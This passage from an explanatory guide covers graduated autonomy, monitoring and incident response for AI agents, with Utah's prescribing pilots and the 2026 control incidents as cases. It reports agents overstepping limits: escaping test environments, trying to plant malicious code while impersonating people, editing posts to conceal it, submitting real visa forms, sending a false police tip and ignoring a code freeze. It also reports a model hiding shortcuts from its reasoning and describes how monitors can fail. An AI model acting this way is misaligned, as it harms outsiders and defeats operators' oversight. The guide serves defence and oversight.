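| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 100 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 month |
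| 300 | 1% | 3 months |
| 500 | 0.6% | 5 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 | 25 years |

The bound is an upper limit on how often the agent fails, not an estimate of it. An agent that never fails could produce 100 clean trials, but so could one that fails 2% of the time.

A company that can tolerate a 1% failure rate therefore needs 300 trials without a failure, which is where the thresholds in the table of stages come from. Even an agent that fails only 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of passing this test. A fairer test allows some failures in exchange for more trials. To keep the bound at 1%, the company needs about 475 trials if it allows one failure, 630 if it allows two, or 915 if it allows four. It has to choose the number of trials and allowed failures beforehand, because a tester who keeps adding trials until the result looks good will eventually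 pass a bad agent.

The 25-year wait in the last row of the table is longer than any company will accept. A company that cannot tolerate one severe failure in 10,000 payments therefore has to prevent it by limiting what the agent can do.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, then check a weekly sample. These steps correspond to proposals, later review and sampled review.

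If a failure is a prescription that could harm the patient, and the physicians find none, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Even after 500, the record would still be compatible with six such prescriptions in every 1,000. That may be acceptable here because the system can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and a poor choice will usually mean irritation or a few lost weeks. The same evidence would be far too weak to let a system prescribe a blood thinner.

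Once the sampling begins, evidence builds up slowly. If the system treated 200 patients a week and physicians checked 20 of them, reaching 3,000 clean checks and a bound of one in 1,000 would take 150 weeks, but the pilot ends after a year.

Accounts of the stages differ. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the second stage alone covers 500 patients, which would bring the total to 600 and lower the bound to 0.5%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that two physicians must approve each early prescription, and later a monthly sample of at least 10%.

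The state also requires that, before the AI leaves the first stage, physicians agree with it in at least 95% of cases and it misses no hard stops. A hard stop is a rule that blocks a prescription or passes the patient to a person, for example because the patient is pregnant or has severe acne. Both conditions are sensible, but a small number of patients provides little evidence that the AI meets either.

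If the AI agrees with physicians in 95 of 100 cases, it meets the first condition, but its true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. The evidence on hard stops depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only five of the first 100 patients were pregnant and the AI stopped all five, its true rate of missing a pregnancy could still be as high as 45%. Waiting for more pregnant patients would be slow and risky. Isolated tests with 300 invented pregnant patients would be better, and if the AI stopped all 300, the upper limit would fall to 1%.

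An AI can also agree with clinicians and still be wrong, because it may share a common medical mistake. In early data from another Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to slides from the State of Utah. That is a good result, but it also means that some disagreements reflect differences of opinion among doctors. Doctronic's grading of each disagreement by its risk to the patient is therefore more informative than the agreement rate alone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, lists grades from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

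### What the calculation leaves out

The formula holds only if someone notices every failure. If reviewers catch only 80% of failures, the bound after n trials with no recorded failures rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, which is 0.75% for 500 patients. Some failures appear only after review, such as a skin reaction three weeks after a physician checks the prescription, so a pilot should also follow up with patients.

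It assumes that the trials are independent. Testing 100 invoices five times each gives 500 results, but if the agent usually does the same thing with the same invoice, those results provide little more information than 100 trials would. An invoice template that the agent always mishandles will also cause a group of failures, but only after a supplier starts using it.

The company must also count every attempt. Suppose it tests ten versions of an agent that each fail 3% of the time. Any one version has only about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, but there is a 39% chance that at least one of the ten will. If the company picks that version and reports its clean record, the record doesn't justify the 3% bound. Testing the chosen version again on new cases fixes this.

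The formula also leaves out attackers, who can keep trying. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities, although no one had reported a serious safety incident among real patients. A count of ordinary patients could not have revealed these weaknesses, though the state's office may be right in concluding that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users.

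The bound, like a success rate, weights all failures equally, so the table of stages has separate counts for wrong amounts and wrong accounts.

### Success on easy tasks may not carry over

An agent can build a long clean record on simple cases and then meet a difficult one. If 290 of the invoice agent's 300 trials were plain invoices and ten were credit notes, the upper bound on its failure rate for credit notes is 26%, however many plain invoices it handled.

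Utah had this problem with its Doctronic pilot. Under the original terms, the pilot could leave its first stage after 250 prescriptions of any kind. Its list of nearly 200 medicines includes both cetirizine, a common allergy tablet, and apixaban, a blood thinner, so cetirizine renewals could have counted as evidence about apixaban renewals. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. An adopter can do the same by dividing the work into kinds of task, counting trials for each, and widening the agent's autonomy only for those with enough trials.

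This works only for differences somebody has thought of. If invoices in a foreign currency cause trouble and nobody has made them a separate group, the problem won't show up in the count. A partial fix is to have the harness send a person any case unlike those in the tests, such as one with a new supplier, a new currency or an unusually long document.

### A new model, prompt or tool can void the evidence

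All of the evidence concerns one version of the agent. Feng and colleagues account for this in their proposal for autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would hold only for a particular model, set of instructions, set of tools and operating environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew it, though a minor update could follow a faster procedure.

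A company can apply this rule without an outside body. When an agent enters a stage, the company records the exact version of each of the agent's parts, and if any part changes, the agent returns to isolated tests. The company should therefore ask its vendor whether it can keep using a fixed version of the model and how much notice it will get before the vendor withdraws that version.

The rule, if applied strictly, could keep an agent from ever reaching the last stage, because the stages in the example take more than a year and vendors replace models more often than that. The company can repeat the stages faster by keeping its 300 test invoices ready to run automatically. It can then observe the new version while the old one keeps working, and have the clerk check only the invoices on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 12 of 300, the clerk judges only those 12. This misses errors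 that both versions make, but the company has already judged the old version's errors to be tolerable.

The company should also keep the old version available in case the new one fails. ASD and its partners recommend being able to return an agent to a version known to behave well.

### Making it possible to go back

Once an organization widens an agent's autonomy, it tends not to narrow it again. Removing a check saves money immediately, the people who did the checking move to other work, and a manager who restores the check has to admit that removing it was a mistake. It helps to write rules for when to restore a check in advance, before anyone has a stake in the decision.

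A rule for reducing an agent's autonomy should distinguish severe errors from minor ones. One payment to a wrong account is enough to return the agent to only proposing payments. But an agent that makes minor errors at the tolerated rate of 1% will make about one a month, and sending it back each time would defeat the purpose of tolerating that rate. Four or more in a month would happen by chance in only about 2% of months, so four is a reasonable trigger. If the true rate rose to 3%, the agent would reach the trigger in about a third of months, with a 73% chance of reaching it at least once within three months. A lower trigger would detect the increase sooner but cause more false alarms.

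Some of these rules can take effect without a meeting. ASD and its partners recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Utah requires companies in its prescribing pilots to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. Such an event immediately pauses the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to human review. The state also says missing a benchmark "stops the advance" instead of extending the timetable.

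The thresholds need numbers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes the rate of agreement with physicians among its benchmarks but doesn't set a figure that the rate must reach. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, judged that the Doctronic pilot has meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. According to Hooper Lundy, Utah's Medical Licensing Board challenged the pilot on patient safety grounds, and the state's AI office declined to suspend it, finding that it was "operating safely at the standard of care". A number agreed in advance would not have ended that argument, but both sides could have checked the pilot's results against it.

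The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did set figures for psychiatric refills by another company, Legion Health. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which they review beforehand, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The requirement becomes stricter as supervision loosens, which is a good principle to copy. The stricter second stage also makes up for the weakness of the first, which an AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a one in eight chance of passing.

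An agent's permission to act can also be set to expire. Utah's agreements last at most 12 months. They can be extended up to twice, for a year each time, but each extension requires a new decision. The invoice agent's permission to pay could likewise lapse every six months unless its owner presents the latest error counts. After a lapse, the agent could only propose payments.

The conditions for resuming should also be in writing, because a pause without them tends to last until people lose patience with it. After an incident during its own testing, the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before restarting them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of its test design. It resumed most of its evaluation activity after making these changes (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*,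 2026).

These rules work only if someone is available to take the work back. If an AI prescribes for 200 patients a week and a physician needs five minutes to review each one, returning to full review takes about 17 hours a week, starting on the day of the failure. A company that cannot find those hours will have to stop the service or leave the AI running unsupervised, so it should arrange for physicians to be available before it reduces the reviews.

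## Monitoring, stopping and recovering

Once a clerk checks only one payment in ten, the company depends on its records to find out what the agent did with the rest, and on its off switch to stop the agent if something goes wrong. It has to set up both in advance, because it can't go back and examine steps the harness didn't save.

### Why agent logs are so long

At every step, the harness sends the model the whole text so far. If it also logs the whole text each time, most of the log is repetition. A 100-step job that adds 500 words per step produces 50,000 words of new text but a log of about 2.5 million words. Saving only what each step adds would make that log about 50 times smaller. But when the harness shortens earlier text to make room, it should also save the shortened version, because an instruction may have been lost, which could explain what the agent did next.

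Even the smaller log is too long to read in full. An agent that processes 2,000 invoices a month, at eight steps each, logs 16,000 steps a month. AI developers have the same problem on a much larger scale. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that they rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, because there is so much data to review (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

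An automatic monitor reduces how much people have to read but creates false alarms. Suppose two of the month's 16,000 steps are harmful, and the monitor catches 80% of harmful steps and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will produce about 160 alerts, of which one or two are genuine. Checking them at five minutes each takes about 13 hours, and a reviewer who has just dismissed fifty in a row may not look closely at the next. Limiting the monitor to the 2,000 steps that send a payment cuts the false alarms to about 20, but it will then miss an email that discloses confidential prices.

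The harness also records only what passes through it. If the agent runs a script, the log contains the command and the script's final output, but it may not include the files the script changed or the websites it contacted. An outside service may even start its own agent. The company therefore needs records from several places.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The exact command, its target and the reply | What the tool did internally |
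| Network traffic | Which services the agent's machine contacted, when, and how much data it sent | The content of encrypted messages, and whether a visit to a permitted site was proper |
| Identity records | Which account or key opened which system | Which agent acted, if several share a key |
| Written reasoning | The plan the model stated, and often its reason for an action | Anything the model did not write down |

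The records are more useful together. An exchange-rate lookup and a large data transfer to a permitted service each look harmless alone, but if the lookup sent 40 megabytes, somebody should investigate. To compare them, the company needs the same job number in every record and synchronized clocks. The bank statement or customer database is a good check on all four records, provided the agent cannot edit it.

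### Can a monitor rely on the agent's written reasoning?

Of these records, only written reasoning seems to explain an action, and it may give a warning beforehand. If the invoice agent writes that it will split a payment to stay below a limit, a monitor can stop the payment.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) gives a reason for caution about judging a model by its written reasoning alone. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google reports that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. This probably happened because a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by changing what it writes,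 which is easier than changing what it does.

Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. It was one accident at one company, so it does not show how often other models leave things out. Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although it tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

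Most adopters do not train models, but they depend on how the developer trained them. A company should ask its vendor whether the developer penalises the content of the model's reasoning during training, and whether customers can see all of that reasoning or only a summary. If the company fine-tunes a model itself, it should not grade the reasoning.

An agent's reasoning is much better evidence of a problem than of its absence. Suppose an agent evades a limit in 1% of its jobs and mentions this in its reasoning in 60% of those cases. If a reviewer reads the reasoning for one job and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the agent evaded a limit falls only from 1% to 0.4%. If the agent mentions it in 20% of cases, the chance falls only to 0.8%. A monitor can use the reasoning to raise an alarm, but should not use it to dismiss an alarm from another record.

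The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. One difficulty is that a model may reason differently when it suspects it is being tested. Even complete records may not show what a model understood. After an incident in its own tests in July, AISI could not be certain when an agent had realised that it was acting in the real world.

### The control incidents of 2026

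A control incident is roughly an event where an agent does something significant that its operator neither asked for nor allowed. Several such incidents became public between July and October.

In July, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to a hacking benchmark. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had also got out of test environments and into real systems. Google and Meta reported similar escapes that summer, according to Johnson. He writes that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands more may have occurred. That number is a guess, but the researchers' inability to rule it out suggests that monitoring was poor.

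The UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes in detail 122 runs of a hacking challenge that the institute set for agents on a simulated network, using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and posed as several people to win approval for it.

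On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The malicious code never got into the project because a human maintainer rejected it. The institute found no resulting harm.

The institute responded impressively quickly, within an hour, but it had taken about three days to notice these actions, which the agents began on 25 July. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Halving the time it took to notice would have saved about a day and a half, compared with half an hour from halving the response time.

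Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of the 43 runs that used it, or 21%. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would act this way elsewhere, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

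The institute says the agents misbehaved because they were persistent, had open internet access, and had no specific instruction to keep their actions off the live internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also made the challenge appear impossible without going beyond its scope. That mistake is only a partial explanation, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Still, one easy precaution that may help is to give an agent a permitted way to report that it cannot finish. Without that option, an invoice agent may invent an order number.

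Anthropic disclosed further cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most of them, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

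In July another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police through a site about unsolved murders. Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October. The tip had been marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so it probably did little harm. The police still criticised the delay. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

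The tip probably went unnoticed for two months partly because sending one form to a public website looks like normal browsing in network records, whereas data leaving through an unusual channel stands out. By the time anyone noticed it, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days could not have investigated. Keeping logs for a year is safer, though those that contain customers' personal data need strict access controls and a deletion date.

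An adopter cannot use these cases to estimate how often an office agent will misbehave, because the test conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find out the most the models could do. Customers cannot buy the models in that configuration, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI had also left safeguards off.

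The visa form case is closer to office work. The model was doing a routine task, and when a page failed to load, it found another way to continue. Any agent that can reach both a practice system and the live one might do the same. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS, which happened while customers were using coding agents for their own work, would probably count as control incidents too.

### What counts as a control incident or a near-miss

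In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards define the task's scope or ensure human oversight, and may be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A control incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

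A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

If the invoice agent pays an unknown account because an attacker hid instructions in an invoice, the agencies would not treat the agent's behaviour as a control incident in itself. If it pays the account because it guessed that a supplier had changed banks, that is a control incident, or a near-miss if the payment system blocks the payment. Staff usually cannot tell an attack from a guess in the first few minutes, so they should respond to both in the same way and classify the event later.

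The definition does not specify how serious an action must be to count as significant. The agencies tell organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. NSA (2026) worded the definition slightly differently in its press release, describing agents that take significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. Under that wording, an agent that disabled its own monitor and did nothing else might not count. A company should follow the definition in the practices, because it especially needs to know when an agent has disabled its monitor.

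The term "control incident" is also much broader than what researchers usually call loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the latter term for situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. AISI's agents breached the limits of their task, but staff could still stop them.

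Near-misses are worth recording because they are more common than incidents. If the payment system blocks 19 of every 20 forbidden payments, a company that records only incidents will record one event for every 20 attempts. It may then attribute that event to bad luck, even though the agent attempts forbidden payments every week.

### The ten US practices

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also apply to deployers. The NSA went further and strongly encouraged all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices. The right-hand column below lists what a company that buys its agents could do.

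| Stage | The agencies' practices | A modest version |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and staff readiness. | Install an off switch, write down when to use it, and rehearse |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | Set alerts for payments and new connections, and trigger one on purpose each month |
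| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Keep logs in a separate account and know how to disable each key |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming. | Have someone other than the agent's owner repeat the case that failed |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Keep a contact list and a draft message |

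Much of the advice on technical controls repeats least privilege and restricted network access. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. For example, a company that has left an old password in a shared folder should assume that the agent will find it.

They recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that the organisation discards after each job. They also recommend restricting anything an agent could use to keep an activity going or communicate without permission, such as a scheduled job or a note that a later agent might read. The reused accounts in AISI's tests show why this matters.

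Discarding a single-use machine may destroy the record of what happened on it. To avoid this, the company can copy logs elsewhere while the job runs and have any alert cancel the disposal. The agent should not have access to the copies. In the UK tests, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code. Hoefer reports that the agencies ask for tamper-resistant logs.

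Another recommendation is a control policy, which sets out how to respond to defined scenarios and how to enforce those responses automatically. For example, if an agent contacts an unapproved address, the policy might require the system to suspend the agent's credentials and alert a named person. Without such a policy, a junior employee who sees an alert on a Saturday may have to decide alone whether to stop a service that customers are using.

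Validating monitors is easy to neglect. If an alert has not gone off for six months, the agent may be behaving well or the alert may be broken. Triggering the alert deliberately is the simplest way to check whether it works.

Johnson reads the document as a warning against relying solely on AI to monitor AI. The sentence he quotes concerns only testing controls with both people and AI systems before using them. But the broader advice is sensible, and experts told his publication that combining human oversight, technical controls and AI systems works best.

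Few organisations seem ready for any of this. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, says that many have tested plans for ransomware and stolen data, but not many have updated them for AI incidents. He gives no figures, so this is an informed impression from a lawyer who advises on cyber incidents. He recommends a free framework from the Coalition for Secure AI as a starting point.

### A response hour by hour

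Suppose the invoice agent may pay up to £200 per invoice and £1,000 a day, and may email suppliers to ask for missing order numbers. A printer sends an invoice for £900. The agent should pass it to the clerk. Instead, it emails the printer to ask for five invoices of £180, and pays all five when they arrive.

An alert reports five payments to one supplier within ten minutes. Each payment is within both limits, and no attacker is involved. This is still a control incident, because the company set the £200 limit so that a person would see larger payments.

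| Time after the alert | Step | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 minutes | Halt | Stop the agent through the harness and hold any payments the bank has not sent |
| 5 to 15 minutes | Revoke access | Disable the agent's keys and sessions, including those of sub-agents and scheduled jobs |
| 15 to 60 minutes | Preserve evidence | Copy the logs, memory, instructions and machine state to separate storage |
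| Same day | Notify | Tell the responsible manager, the bank, the printer and the vendor |
| Next few days | Verify containment | Find the cause, search for similar cases, fix the controls and test them |
| After that | Resume | A manager decides whether the agent restarts, and with what permissions |

The mechanism for halting an agent must work even if the agent ignores instructions, as Replit's agent did during a code freeze. Halting an agent does not stop actions it has already started, such as a payment queued at the bank.

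The company should find out beforehand how much the switch turns off. If it stops every agent at once, staff may hesitate to shut down twelve agents because of five odd payments. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation that cannot observe why an AI system acted as it did may fail to grasp how far an incident extends and suspend far more than necessary. Good records can help the company stop only the agents it needs to.

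**Revoking the agent's access** by disabling its keys cuts off anything the halt missed, such as a second copy of the agent. If the agent shares a key with the payroll program, disabling that key will also stop salary payments, which is another reason to give each agent its own identity.

**Preserving evidence.** Staff should copy all the evidence before they restart or repair anything. They can ask the agent why it took an action, such as splitting an invoice, but should treat its answer as a lead to check against the tool calls and emails. They should not let the agent clean up the effects of its own actions.

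**Notify.** If there is money to recover, the company should contact the bank first. The printer needs to know because its books now show five invoices where there should be one. The vendor may have records that the company lacks, and can check whether other customers have the same problem. If personal data has leaked, EU and UK law generally requires the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the leak, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk.

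Expectations for AI developers are becoming stricter. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. An earlier proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would give them at most 24 hours after discovery to notify a government agency. Such a deadline would have done little to speed up disclosure of the false police tip, because most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip.

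**Verifying containment.** The company might change the payment system so that its limit applies to the total paid to a supplier over a week, and restrict the agent's emails to a fixed question about order numbers. It would then give the agent several large invoices in an isolated environment. A few tests of the new payment limit are enough if it is ordinary software that works the same way every time. It would take hundreds of tests to show that the agent no longer tries to evade the limit.

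Staff should also search the old records for other payments just below £200. The agent may have asked three more suppliers to split their invoices, and their replies could arrive after it restarts. AISI likewise decided to audit its past evaluations for behaviour it might have missed, and worked with GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, to remove what its agent had left there.

According to Johnson, the agencies want senior leaders to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart an agent, once briefed on the risks. In a small firm, this could be the owner. A restarted agent should at first be allowed only to propose payments, and its other permissions should be restored only as it proves reliable.

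The agencies also call for a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. A candid report helps prevent the next incident, but Hoefer points out that it could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what a company knew and when. A company that never records the cause is likely to repeat the mistake, so it is better to ask a lawyer early how to handle the report than to write little down, as some companies will be tempted to do.

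In this example, staff halt the agent, revoke its access and preserve the evidence within an hour, but the alert does the most to limit the damage. A fault that goes unnoticed for two months, as the police tip did, could cost about £60,000 even with a cap of £1,000 a day, however quickly staff then stop the agent.

### What affected outsiders get

The printer had no part in choosing or supervising the agent. Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave people in this position dangerously exposed (*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*).

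The agencies tell organisations to create channels through which affected third parties can report incidents and provide information, and one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties. But this advice is addressed to the organisation that runs the agent, and it is voluntary, so an outsider who hears nothing cannot use it to demand an answer. The criticism is therefore largely right, although voluntary advice could not have given victims enforceable rights.

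A reporting channel is little help to outsiders who receive a strange message, because they may not know that an agent sent it or whose agent it was. The Philadelphia police could hardly have reported the false tip to Anthropic before learning where it came from. A company can help by having its agent identify itself in every message and include a contact address that a person monitors. This costs the company almost nothing, and the printer might have used such an address to ask why it needed to send five invoices instead of one.

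Outsiders can sometimes stop an agent before its operator notices a problem. In the UK case, the open-source maintainer did so by refusing suspicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A company should check invoices, code and requests from strangers just as carefully when the sender may be an agent. It should also keep a copy of anything odd, because the agent's operator may need it to find out what happened.
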